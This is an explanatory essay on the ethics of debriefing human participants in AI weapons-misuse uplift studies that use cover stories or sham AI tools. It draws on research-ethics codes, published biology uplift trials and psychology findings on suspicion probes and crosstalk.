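# Debriefing participants after AI misuse experiments that used a cover story or a sham tool

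## What is concealed in these experiments and what debriefing is for

Debriefing is what researchers tell participants, ask them and do for them once their part in a study is over. *Psychology researchers aren’t paying enough attention to debriefing their participants* (Jarrett, 2010) describes it as "telling them the truth about what happened and why, and listening to their feedback". Telling the truth carries little risk in most experiments, but it can carry more in those that test whether artificial intelligence helps people plan serious harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If the researchers hid the purpose of the experiment, or gave some participants an AI tool that did not really work, they owe those people an honest account afterwards, and help with any distress. But that account may also confirm which of the AI's answers were correct. This makes it an information hazard,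 meaning a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Debriefing also cannot make participants forget what they learned during the experiment.

These experiments, called uplift studies, measure how much better people perform a task with access to an AI system than without it. Researchers usually assign volunteers at random to one of two groups, or "arms". One arm gets the AI system, generally a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind ChatGPT, and the other gets what people had before, typically a web browser. Both arms attempt the same tasks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that the name is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement.

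Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, are interested in harmful capability uplift, the extra capacity for harm that a user gains from an advanced AI model over and above conventional tools. They write it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it)

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend proxy tasks, which are safer but use skills similar to those the dangerous task requires. Proxy tasks also make concealment possible, because the more ordinary a task looks, the harder it is for participants to tell what it stands for.

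### Forms of concealment

Researchers can hide three different things, and each leaves a different mess to clear up.

Researchers give a false purpose when they tell volunteers something untrue about why the study exists. For example, they might say that the volunteers are testing homework software when the real aim is to measure how much AI helps with weapons planning.

A cover story is a false or incomplete account of a study's purpose, given so that knowing the purpose does not change participants' behaviour. An incomplete account such as "We are studying how people use AI to answer biology questions" could be accurate and still leave out why those questions were chosen. The line between false and incomplete is blurry in practice, because a volunteer who hears part of the purpose will usually assume the rest is innocent. During debriefing, the researcher has to withdraw a false account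 but only has to add to an incomplete one.

A sham tool, the counterpart of a placebo, is presented as a working AI system but lacks the capability under test. A researcher could build one from a much weaker model or a script, as long as it looks the same on screen as the real tool. Participants can hold a false belief about the tool itself even if the researcher is entirely open about the experiment's purpose.

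These kinds of deception predate AI. Sieber (1995) sorted the deceptions in four years of a leading social psychology journal by method, with separate categories for a bogus device or role, a false purpose and false feedback. Sieber found that computers had partly replaced confederates (research assistants who pretend to be fellow participants). The closest precedent for the sham tool is probably the "bogus pipeline", which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described in 1971. They used a machine that supposedly measured a person's true feelings, took steps to convince the person that it worked, and then asked the person to predict its reading. People who believed in the machine had a reason to be candid. A sham AI also has to be convincing, because it controls for nothing if the participant does not believe in it.

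### Why a researcher might want to hide something

The standard argument for a cover story is that people behave differently when they know a study's purpose. In a case discussed in an Online Ethics Center commentary, a researcher defends deception by arguing that participants who knew her purposes would give biased reports about themselves, partly because they want to please the experimenter. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let people guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Page (1969), in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, re-examined an experiment that seemed to condition people's attitudes toward nonsense syllables. He argued that the participants had noticed what the experimenters wanted and gone along with it. That experiment already used deception, so a cover story does not guarantee that participants won't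 guess the purpose.

It is unclear how far this carries over to uplift studies. Page and the ethics commentary both deal with attitudes, which people can easily adjust when they report them. An uplift study scores answers as right or wrong, so participants would find it hard to do better just to please the researchers, but they could easily do worse. A volunteer who realises that a question bears on weapons might hold back or refuse to go on, while another might try unusually hard because the subject seems important. People who sign up for a study openly about weapons may also differ from those who sign up for a software trial. All of these are plausible guesses rather than measured effects.

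Researchers may also withhold which questions matter to a weapons programme for security, because telling participants would itself spread sensitive knowledge. This motive is rare in ordinary psychology. Once a participant has handed in the last answer, knowing the purpose can no longer bias that person's results. The security reason still applies after the session, and this causes most of the difficulty in debriefing participants in these studies.

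Sham tools address a different problem, the effect of participants' expectations. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who together discussed 16 uplift studies, seven of them at least partly about worst-case misuse. The practitioners said that blinding participants to AI access (keeping them from knowing whether they have it) is often infeasible, because people converse with the system openly and it is central to how they do the task. Scores may then reflect what participants expect AI to do for them as well as what it can do. Someone who believes the AI is brilliant might persist longer, or might accept a wrong answer without question. Someone in the internet arm might feel disadvantaged and give up early.

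The usual partial remedy is to keep the people who score and analyse the results from knowing who had the AI. This removes the effect of the scorers' expectations but not of the participants' own. A sham tool would also address the participants' expectations by letting two groups believe equally that they have a good AI. Participants would still know they had an AI, which practitioners find infeasible to hide.

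Whether a sham is worth using depends on the question. Paskov and colleagues say that researchers can treat expectations as a confound to control for or as an integral part of realistic AI use. If a government wants to know what happens when people get hold of a real product, the answer should include the effect of expectations, since real attackers will have them too. A sham is useful only for isolating what the model itself contributes. The interviews report the experience of a small group, mostly based in the United States and including one person from an AI company. They give good reason to think that expectations could matter, but no estimate of how much.

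### What published studies did

Two biological uplift studies report their methods in some detail. The researchers who ran each study described it as the largest of its kind when it appeared. Neither study seems to have hidden from participants which arm they were in.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Over 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model a longer virology workflow. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three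 tasks, which was the main measure. The difference was not significant. The LLM arm had numerically higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a later pooled analysis put the likely benefit on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Hong and colleagues caution that mid-2025 results don't show what newer systems might do.

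It was infeasible to blind participants to their own allocation, but the allocation was hidden from nearly everyone else, including the investigators, the statistician and all but two study coordinators. Participants worked under invented names such as "Wise Wolf", and the coordinators mixed samples from both arms before anyone assessed them. The two arms sat in separate spaces. All participants had received four hours of LLM training before random assignment, so the internet arm had practised with a kind of tool they then had to do without.

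The surveys from this trial are relevant to the worry about expectations. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet arm became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people who had LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs were helping. The surveys can't show whether these expectations, or the changes in them, affected how well people did.

Hong and colleagues report that an ethics board approved the protocol, that everyone gave written informed consent, and that the recruitment and consent materials stressed that taking part was voluntary. Volunteers must have known about the random assignment, because refusing it was a ground for exclusion. But the paper does not give the consent wording or the stated purpose, so a reader cannot tell whether participants knew that the trial concerned biological misuse. Exit surveys asked about unauthorised AI use and which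 resources had been helpful, among other things. Hong and colleagues give the final day of the study as the date of last follow-up and do not mention a debriefing, though one may well have taken place, since papers often leave such things out.

The earlier study is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It involved 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The designers divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages, and every participant completed a written research task for each. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy. Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher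 for students, and completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues convert the result to U = 1.15.

Participants in this study probably knew its purpose. Before starting, they gave informed consent and were trained on dual-use research, meaning research that can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. A separate session on confidentiality emphasised that information from the study could help an adversary carry out an attack. Participants could also tell from the instructions which arm they were in. Those with GPT-4 were told that they could use it alongside anything else they found helpful, and those without it were told that any use of generative AI would disqualify them.

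OpenAI does not report whether the experts with AI access knew that their model was different from the students'. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version. OpenAI's appendices cover screening, training, instructions and security at length, including the precaution of choosing tasks that did not together form one usable procedure. Active Site took a similar precaution. OpenAI's appendices do not mention what participants were told afterwards.

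Little is documented beyond these two studies. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. No sample size is available for four of them, and the table does not record what participants were told. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that it is often very difficult to work out from model cards, the summary documents that developers publish with a model, what an uplift study involved. The interviews mention one practice for the end of a study, an "amnesty" period meant to protect the data by letting participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

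No published weapons-related uplift study appears to have used a sham tool. The minimum design from Vaccaro and colleagues, which tests people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, does not include one either. The published record is weak evidence about unpublished studies, since practitioners did not expect three of the 16 studies in the interviews ever to be published. Still, without published examples, advice on debriefing after a sham has to come from precedents in psychology and medicine, and from reasoning about how this case differs.

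### An invented example

In a hypothetical study, researchers tell 120 volunteers that the purpose is to test a study assistant. Forty get a working model, 40 get a sham that looks the same, and 40 get only the internet and believe they are the comparison group for the study assistant. Each volunteer answers five questions, and the researchers hide the questions' relevance to weapons planning. The working model is right 70% of the time and the sham 10%.

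This experiment uses all three forms of concealment. Every volunteer has a false idea of its purpose, and none knows why the researchers chose those five questions. The 40 people with the sham tool also have a false idea of what it is.

The design allows two comparisons that an ordinary uplift study cannot make. The difference in results between the working arm and the sham arm should come from the model's capability, because participants in both believed they had a real assistant. The difference between the sham arm and the internet arm should show the effect of that belief alone. But this second comparison does not fully isolate belief, because the sham, unlike a sugar pill, does harm by giving a wrong answer nine times out of ten.

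If volunteers copy their tool's answers, the working arm averages 3.5 right answers out of five and the sham arm averages 0.5, a ratio of 7. If the internet arm averaged two right answers (a number chosen only for illustration), the real uplift would be 3.5 / 2, or 1.75. Using the sham arm as the baseline would therefore overstate the uplift by a factor of four.

Each AI arm produces 200 answers. On average, the working tool gives 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and the sham gives 20 right and 180 wrong. So when the debriefing starts, most people who used the sham believe several false things about the subject, and most people who used the working tool know several true things that the researchers would rather not spread. Nobody in either group can tell from the screen which group they are in.

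### The two jobs of a debriefing

Psychologists usually trace the division of debriefing into dehoaxing and desensitizing to two 1976 papers by David Holmes, one on each. Dehoaxing reveals the deception and corrects the false beliefs it caused. Desensitizing relieves distress about what participants did, felt or learned about themselves.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Jarrett mentions, illustrate the difference between dehoaxing and desensitizing. Milgram's participants thought they were giving another person electric shocks. Dehoaxing means convincing them that nobody received a shock. But they also learned something true about themselves, that they were willing to press the switch, and desensitizing has to deal with that.

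The two jobs correspond to two duties in the ethical code quoted in *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2022): to take reasonable steps to correct participants' misconceptions, and to minimise any harm that the researcher learns the procedures have done. Researchers may not fulfil these duties well. Almost two decades after Holmes, Sieber was still asking for more attention to "appropriate debriefing and desensitizing". A better script can help, as Greenspan and Loftus found that an enhanced debriefing outperformed the typical one.

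*A Procedure for Explaining Experiments Involving Deception* (Mills, 1976) gives novice experimenters a debriefing procedure, which Mills developed over 20 years, and a worked scenario. He warned that the debriefing may itself do harm unless the researcher conducts it with great care. Greenspan and Loftus, citing Holmes, note that people who have just learned of one deception may take the debriefing as the set-up for another. Volunteers who have just used a fake AI therefore have good reason to doubt what the researcher tells them next.

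Mills's warning applies especially to the invented study. For Milgram's participants, the truth was at least partly a relief, since nobody had been hurt. Here the truth is worse than the cover story. A volunteer who believed she had tried out a study assistant learns that she spent the session on questions relevant to weapons. Dehoaxing therefore causes the distress that desensitizing then has to relieve. The obvious way to comfort her, "don't worry, those answers were wrong," gives away information about the answers.

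How much a researcher reveals therefore has to be a decision, and it helps to separate three levels:

- Study-level disclosure tells participants what the study did overall: "We were measuring whether AI could help with weapons planning, and some of the assistants were shams."
- Arm-level disclosure tells a participant which group they were in, and so whether their own tool worked: "Yours was a sham."
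- Item-level disclosure tells a participant which particular answers or outputs were right or wrong: "Your answer to the third question was correct."

A psychologist debriefing someone after a memory experiment can usually go through all three without hesitation. In the invented study, item-level disclosure would confirm 140 previously unconfirmed answers.

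## What the rules require researchers to disclose, and when they may hold back

Researchers who hide something from participants in an uplift study have to rely on general rules about deception, because the main codes of research ethics weren't written with such studies in mind. These rules broadly agree that researchers should tell participants about a deception afterwards, but they differ on deadlines, whether participants can withdraw their data, and what justifies withholding information.

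### The main rules

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) sets out the most detailed duties. It binds the association's members, and other bodies can choose to apply it. Under standard 8.07, psychologists may use deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception to participants as early as feasible, preferably at the end of each person's participation and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

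Standard 8.08, which covers debriefing in general, requires psychologists to give participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions the psychologists know of. If "scientific or humane values justify delaying or withholding this information", psychologists must instead take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm.

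This exception is in Standard 8.08. Standard 8.07 has a deadline and no exception of its own. It does cross-refer to 8.08, so a psychologist could argue that the exception covers deceptions too, but the more cautious reading is that it doesn't. On that reading, the researchers in the invented study of 120 volunteers must disclose that the stated purpose was false and that some of the assistants were shams. They have more room to withhold whether a particular answer was right, because that falls under 8.08. But they know that the sham gave 180 wrong answers, and a volunteer who believes one of them has a misconception that the study caused, so the researchers need the exception to leave those answers uncorrected.

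The code does not define "humane value", so it is unclear whether protecting strangers from a weapon counts as one. One of its general principles commits psychologists to safeguarding "other affected persons" as well as the people they work with. A standard on psychological testing also lets them refuse to release test data to protect a client "or others" from substantial harm. That standard covers assessment rather than research, but it shows that harm to third parties can be a reason for withholding information. It seems fair to read 8.08 the same way, though an ethics committee could disagree.

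The association's 1982 principles, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, attached a heavier duty to this exception. They gave an investigator who withheld information "a special responsibility" to monitor the research and ensure that it didn't harm participants. Reviewers of an uplift study could reasonably ask for this older standard, since participants can't report a problem caused by something they don't know about.

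The association is now revising its code. Under the draft, also titled *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), psychologists would have to explain a deception no later than immediately after data collection. To withhold information, they would need a written justification in the research protocol, instead of the current grounds of "scientific or humane values". The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that 66 groups had commented on the draft. The programme for an August 2026 session, the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still mentions a "current draft", so the 2017 text appears to remain in force.

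The main US regulation is the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, usually called the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and fifteen other federal departments and agencies published the current version in 2017. An ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve any departure from normal informed consent. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, the university's guidance for its own researchers, lists the conditions. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, meaning that any harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. The study must not be practicable without changing the consent process, and the change must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also give participants further relevant information afterwards "whenever appropriate".

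"Whenever appropriate" leaves a lot to the IRB's judgement. The Common Rule sets no deadline for providing this later information and doesn't link it to a right to withdraw data. The minimal-risk condition is much less flexible. If an IRB thinks that learning the truth could leave volunteers seriously distressed, it may have to reject the concealment, however good the debriefing is.

IRBs may also be the wrong bodies to judge danger to the public. Under the Common Rule, when they assess a study's risks, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. An IRB could therefore protect participants well and still have no clear mandate to ask whether the debriefing endangers anyone else.

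In Canada, institutions that receive money from the three federal research agencies follow the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, a policy statement on research with humans. Researchers who want to alter consent must satisfy a research ethics board that they meet its criteria. Health Sciences North, a hospital, lists these criteria for its staff. They resemble the American ones but also require researchers to define precisely what they are altering. According to JIBC's *Free and Informed Consent*, which restates the policy, such research must include a debriefing "whenever it is possible, practicable and appropriate". The debriefing may offer participants the chance to refuse consent and withdraw their data.

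The British Psychological Society's code of human research ethics gives particular weight to how participants will react when they learn of a deception. Under the code, a deception is inappropriate if they are likely to be angry or to object. Researchers who plan to withhold information must say so in the protocol they submit for ethics review and describe how they will prevent harm. After collecting the data, they must give participants the information needed to understand the research. For the invented study, researchers could test the likely reaction beforehand by describing the whole design to people similar to the volunteers and asking how they would feel.

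### Studies outside the rules

Most of these rules may not apply to a private company's uplift study. The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports, as the headings in Universidad Central del Caribe's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) indicate, so it may not cover a study that a company funds itself. If no psychologists work on the study, the psychologists' codes won't apply either. State law, contracts or the company's own policies may still apply.

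Companies can submit to review anyway, as Active Site did when an ethics board approved its laboratory trial. The American Psychological Association's draft would close part of the gap by requiring psychologists who work independently of any institution or funder to meet standards comparable to those for IRB-approved research. But it would not cover studies that engineers run without psychologists. It seems best for researchers the rules don't cover to follow the stricter rules voluntarily, particularly because a company testing its own AI has an interest in how the results look.

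### Withdrawing data

Some participants do use their right to withdraw their data. In the first of two experiments by Greenspan and Loftus, nine of the 389 people who completed both sessions withdrew their consent after the debriefing. The deception was mild, involving false details about a short video of a theft. A volunteer who learns that she has contributed to research on weapons might feel much more strongly.

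The best argument for telling participants the real purpose is that offering them withdrawal is close to meaningless unless they know it. If the 120 volunteers still think they tested a study assistant, they can't decide whether they object to what they actually took part in.

Withdrawals can distort the results if they are more common in one arm. Suppose the 40 people in the working arm gave 140 right answers, and six who answered all five questions correctly withdraw because their success alarms them. The remaining 34 people gave 110 right answers, so the arm's average falls from 3.5 to about 3.2. If the internet arm still averages two, the measured uplift drops from 1.75 to about 1.62. Researchers should accept this loss and report how many people withdrew from each arm, without pressuring anyone to stay.

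Withdrawal also depends on whether researchers can find the participant's data. According to William & Mary's guidance, withdrawal isn't feasible if they collected the data without identifiers or links to identifiers. Researchers can label data with invented names and still find it, as long as someone keeps the list that connects those names to people. Participants should know when that person will destroy the list. Under the psychologists' code, researchers who use deception can wait until the debriefing to ask for consent to use recordings of participants' voices or images, but they must ask then if they haven't already obtained it.

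### Why tell everything, and why not

The argument for full disclosure is that it respects participants. Someone who agreed to test a study assistant did not agree to help measure how useful AI is for weapons planning. The researchers took that decision away from her, and telling her what happened gives back only part of it. Researchers also benefit from silence because it helps them avoid complaints and withdrawals, so there is good reason to distrust them when they decide that participants are better off not knowing.

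Participants can also benefit from learning the truth. Greenspan and Loftus cite earlier evidence that people particularly enjoy deception studies and feel they learn more from them. They also warn that deception can make people suspicious of research in general. If a company recruited people for weapons-related research and never told them so, the public would have a fairly good reason to be suspicious.

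The argument for limiting disclosure is that it can cause harm. A participant might be hurt, for instance, to learn that the researchers selected her for an unflattering trait, and in an uplift study disclosure might also harm people outside the study.

These two kinds of harm don't justify withholding the same amount of information. Researchers may want to spare participants the shock of learning that a study was about weapons, but standard 8.07 forbids deception about research likely to cause severe distress. If the truth is too upsetting to tell, they probably shouldn't have used the cover story. Milder distress calls for a careful debriefing and doesn't seem to justify skipping it.

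Preventing harm to strangers is a better reason to withhold information, but it applies to fewer facts. Nearly everything researchers must disclose out of respect for participants concerns the study's purpose and the deception, while most of the danger lies in the answers to the study's questions. A volunteer can understand what the researchers did to her, be angry about it and withdraw her data without learning whether her answers were right, so withholding the answers usually does her little harm. The main exception is a false belief that could injure her or someone else in ordinary life, such as a mistaken belief that a household product is safe to handle, which researchers should correct.

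The exception in standard 8.08 allows researchers to delay or withhold information, but not to tell participants anything false. Researchers who hold something back should also tell participants that they are doing so, because a debriefing that only looks complete deceives them a second time.

### What phishing experiments add

Researchers who study phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other private details) have already argued about whether it can be kinder not to debrief people. Warning people first would spoil many of these experiments, so the targets may not know they are in a study. In 2005, a team at Indiana University that included the security researcher Markus Jakobsson sent students messages that appeared to come from their friends. The team told the students afterwards, and some were furious.

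Peter Finn and Jakobsson later discussed whether debriefing in such cases can do more harm than silence. A student who deleted the message and forgot about it has suffered no obvious harm, but the debriefing tells her that researchers targeted her without asking. A student who fell for the message may also feel foolish. Without a debriefing, though, students can't complain or withdraw, and they miss a useful warning about their own habits.

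The case for saying nothing looks much weaker in the invented uplift study. Its volunteers know that they took part in research, so silence wouldn't return them to their earlier state. They would be left with the researchers' false account, and some would still be relying on the sham tool's wrong answers. They might also recognise the study when the results come out, and learn the truth from a newspaper with nobody to answer their questions. In the phishing case, debriefing might hurt the person who receives it, whereas in an uplift study the most serious harm would fall on people outside the study, and researchers can prevent most of it by leaving out the dangerous details. As in the phishing case, reviewers should still examine the risks of a debriefing before the study starts.

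### Agreeing in advance to be misled

The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed "authorized deception" as a more respectful way to deceive participants. Before the study, researchers tell volunteers that they have misdescribed some part of it and will explain later. Volunteers who object can decline. Those who continue still have a false belief, but they have agreed to be misled about some part of the study.

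US regulations use a version of this idea in the Common Rule, which exempts certain "benign behavioral interventions" on adults from much of its usual process. According to the definition reproduced in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, the intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The investigator must also have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles in noisy conditions. Studies that mislead participants about their nature or purposes qualify only if the participants agreed in advance to being unaware or misled. The Association for Psychological Science's *Revision to the Common Rule* calls the exemption for benign behavioral interventions the most relevant new one for behavioural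 and social scientists.

Full review seems more appropriate for the invented study than the exemption. Answering five questions on a screen is brief and painless, but some volunteers may well find the hidden weapons purpose offensive, and the researchers have reason to expect this. The exemption also does not require debriefing, so relying on it would remove a protection that these volunteers particularly need.

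Authorized deception can also distort the results. Volunteers who know that the researchers have misdescribed something may start to suspect the tool. Even though both AI arms would receive the same warning, it could bias the comparison between them, because a suspicious volunteer would probably stop trusting a tool that is wrong nine times out of ten much sooner than one that is usually right. Researchers could measure these suspicions by asking everyone at the end, before the debriefing, what they believed about their tool.

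People can also agree never to learn certain facts if they know roughly what they are giving up. A consent form might include: "We will not tell you which answers were correct, even after the study, because some of them could help someone cause harm." That gives participants enough information to decide, but it also reveals a good deal about the topic, which the cover story is meant to hide.

A vaguer consent form protects the cover story but makes the consent less informed. Someone who agrees that "some details will remain confidential" might picture trade secrets. If weapons research never occurred to her, she hasn't agreed to be kept ignorant of it. William & Mary also requires researchers to screen out people who might refuse if they knew the true purpose, but it is hard to ask about objections to weapons research without mentioning weapons. Researchers could give volunteers a list of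 sensitive subjects, perhaps including animal testing, surveillance and weapons, ask which they would refuse to help study, and exclude those who tick weapons. This doesn't reveal which subject is the real one, but it still gives volunteers a clue, which a longer list would weaken but not remove.

Advance agreement is therefore best treated as provisional. It can justify misleading a participant for the length of the study, but not hiding the purpose forever, because she couldn't have known what she was agreeing to. After the researchers reveal the purpose, they can ask again whether she accepts that the answers will stay confidential and whether they may keep her data. If she doesn't want them to keep her data, they can remove it. If she objects to the confidentiality, they may still have to withhold the answers because of the danger to other people, but they can't then cite her consent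 as the justification.

### A test for the invented study

For each fact, the researchers can ask whether they deceived the volunteers about it, whether a volunteer needs it to decide about her data or to stay safe, and whether disclosing it would help someone do serious harm. The answers lead to the following decisions for the 120 volunteers.

| Fact | Decision | Reason to record |
|---|---|---|
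| The study measured whether AI helps with weapons planning | Tell everyone | The stated purpose was false, and nobody can make an informed choice about withdrawal without the real one |
| Some of the assistants were shams | Tell everyone | The sham was a deception |
| Whether a volunteer's own assistant was a sham | Tell, unless the board accepts a specific reason not to | The 40 people who used the sham have a strong claim to know, but the answer also affects how far people trust what their tool produced |
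| Overall results | Offer a summary when it is ready | Participants should have a chance to learn the results, without details that point to correct answers |
| How each question bears on weapons planning | Withhold | Volunteers can understand their part in the study without it, and it could help an attacker |
| Which answers were right | Withhold, except to correct an error that could hurt someone in ordinary life | Confirmation could help an attacker |
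| That the researchers are withholding something, and why | Tell everyone | Otherwise the debriefing is a second deception |

The third row is the hardest because Standard 8.07 requires an explanation of the deception, but its wording doesn't settle whether "some of the tools were shams" is enough for someone who used one. If the board allows the researchers to withhold which tool a participant used, they should withhold it from both AI arms. Telling only the sham users would let the other AI users work out that their tool was real.

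Researchers propose what to disclose and what to withhold, but they shouldn't make the final decision because they benefit from an easy debriefing. An ethics board should approve the plan before recruitment starts. The board may lack the expertise or mandate to judge danger to the public, so someone with security knowledge who doesn't work on the study should advise it. The plan should cover how to respond to questions such as whether a participant's answer was correct, so that the person conducting the debriefing doesn't have to improvise.

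William & Mary's guidance requires a protocol to explain why the deception is necessary, which alternatives the researchers rejected and what the debriefing will contain. In the debriefing, researchers must specify what information they "withheld or falsified", and the guidance states no exception for dangerous facts. A review board would have to decide whether a general description, such as "we are not telling you which answers were correct", is specific enough.

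For each withheld fact, the protocol should also state who could be harmed and how, why a less detailed statement wouldn't prevent the harm, and what participants will be told instead. Fully explaining why a fact is dangerous might also be dangerous, so the researchers can give the general reason in the protocol and keep the specifics in a restricted annex for the board and the security adviser. Participants should receive the general reason and the board's contact details, so that they can challenge the decision with someone other than the people who misled them.

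## When to tell participants, and what to do first

After a board has approved what researchers will disclose, the researchers still have to decide when to disclose it. Disclosure can't be undone, and it affects how participants think and act afterward. A volunteer who has just learned that the study was about weapons may misremember what she suspected an hour earlier. She may also want to keep her notes, or tell a friend who is scheduled to take part the following week.

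### The end of a session

A sensible order is to shut off the tool, collect notes and devices, ask participants what they suspected, record which tool they think they had, offer an amnesty for rule-breaking, and only then explain the deception. Psychologists have long asked suspicion questions before a debriefing. The security steps are based mostly on reasoning about these studies.

Researchers should end participants' access to the tool before revealing the deception, because the reveal tells participants which of their questions mattered. A participant who still has access could go back and ask for more, perhaps only out of curiosity. Researchers should cancel the login rather than just close the browser tab, which a participant can reopen. They should do this at the same point in both AI arms, so that the timing doesn't show which tool was the sham.

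Researchers next collect notes and study devices, before participants learn what the study was about. Someone who knows that her notes bear on weapons planning might want to keep them, to show a journalist or to check later what she had been part of. If the opening instructions say that everyone hands everything in, collecting it won't look like a sign of alarm. Researchers can end a remote session but can't collect a photograph that a participant took of the screen, which is a fairly strong reason to run these studies in person.

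The researcher then asks about suspicion, moving from broad questions to narrow ones. They might begin with "What do you think this study was about?", go on to "Did anything seem odd?", and end with "Did you ever doubt that the assistant was what we said it was?" Psychologists call this a funnel. The narrow questions come last because they hint at the deception, and a participant who heard the final one first would start doubting the assistant. In a survey of 77 social psychologists who use deception, 84% said they ask about suspicion before the debriefing, and 55% described using a funnel. The true figures could be lower, because researchers who don't ask these questions may have been less likely to answer the survey.

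### What people will admit

Participants often don't admit that they were suspicious. *Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* (Taylor and Shepperd, 1996) describes a pilot session in which a graduate student filled in for a participant who had cancelled. The seven real participants didn't know that the student was in on the deception. When the experimenter left the room, they compared the feedback they had received and worked out that it was false. The experimenter later told them that the study had involved deception and asked three times whether anyone had been suspicious, but nobody admitted it. Six of the seven also answered written questions as if they still believed the cover story.

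Seven people in one room are only an anecdote, but larger experiments suggest the same thing. In one with 624 psychology students, a confederate met half of them in the hallway and warned them that the feedback they were about to receive was fake. Raters later scored how fully each student admitted to having heard about the study, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Warned students averaged 1.21, and the others 1.10.

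In a follow-up with 139 students, the confederate gave the warning inside the laboratory, where there were fewer distractions. After a stronger appeal to scientific integrity, the students had to spend at least five minutes answering questions on a computer. This time, 36 of the 69 warned students showed clear awareness of the deception. Some of the other 33 may not have listened to the confederate or believed the warning.

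In the follow-up, students offered an extra course credit for naming the study's purpose reported more suspicion but were less likely to admit that someone had told them about the study. They may have feared losing the credit. Researchers who mainly want to find leaks should therefore be wary of rewarding correct guesses.

When 456 other students considered hypothetical situations of this kind, 44% said that worry about ruining the study would influence whether they spoke up, and 39% mentioned losing credit or payment. Before the first question, researchers can address both worries by promising that answers won't affect pay and explaining that an honest "I guessed" helps the study. Putting the questions on a screen also seems to help a little. Even so, a low count of suspicious participants is weak evidence that the cover story worked. The psychologist David Chester has complained, according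 to the Association for Psychological Science, that his field has never systematically validated its suspicion questions.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether it matters that these questions come before the reveal. In the 624-student experiment, average awareness rose from 1.78 before the debriefing to 2.32 after it. Some students may have become more honest, while others may have claimed to have seen through the trick to save face. The preprint *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* counts against the face-saving explanation, because participants reported no more suspicion when the researchers admitted the deception first. But asking beforehand takes almost no effort, and researchers can ask again afterwards and report both answers.

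In a study with a sham tool, researchers also need to know which tool each person thinks they had. Suppose they ask the 80 AI users in the invented study whether their assistant was a leading model or a much weaker one, and 60 answer correctly. Guessing would have produced about 40 correct answers, so the sham probably didn't serve its purpose, which was to give the two arms equal expectations.

A volunteer may have worked out that the tool was a sham from a few of its mistakes, even if the disguise was sound. It therefore helps to ask, before the reveal, when she became suspicious and why, because researchers can't reliably collect this information afterward. Doubts in the first few minutes suggest that the tool looked wrong, whereas later doubts suggest that its answers made her suspicious.

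The amnesty is the last step before the reveal. Taylor and Shepperd's experience suggests it could do more than protect the data. Their participants couldn't admit what they knew without admitting they had talked when told not to. An amnesty for an uplift study should cover using other AI tools, discussing the tasks, hearing about the study in advance and keeping copies of anything. A volunteer will find it much easier to admit photographing her screen while she still thinks she was testing a study assistant than after she learns that the photograph concerns weapons.

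Researchers must promise only what they can deliver. They can offer not to cut anyone's pay, but if their security plan would require them to report certain admissions, they need to say so before anyone confesses. They should repeat the offer just after the reveal, because some people will only then understand why a forgotten photograph matters.

### How well people keep a secret

The main scientific reason to delay the reveal is to prevent crosstalk, in which participants pass details of a study to people who haven't yet taken part. Someone who has heard that half the assistants are fake will spend the session testing whether hers is real. Crosstalk can even create a result. *Participant Crosstalk* (Edlund, Lange and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1970 conformity study in which the predicted effect appeared only among people who already knew about the experiment.

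Edlund and colleagues cite estimates of crosstalk ranging from under 10% to 78%. The highest comes from a 1970 paper by Edward Lichtenstein, "Please don't talk to anyone about this experiment", whose title suggests that asking participants to keep quiet can fail. Edlund and colleagues describe the evidence from a 1974 experiment on such requests as mixed.

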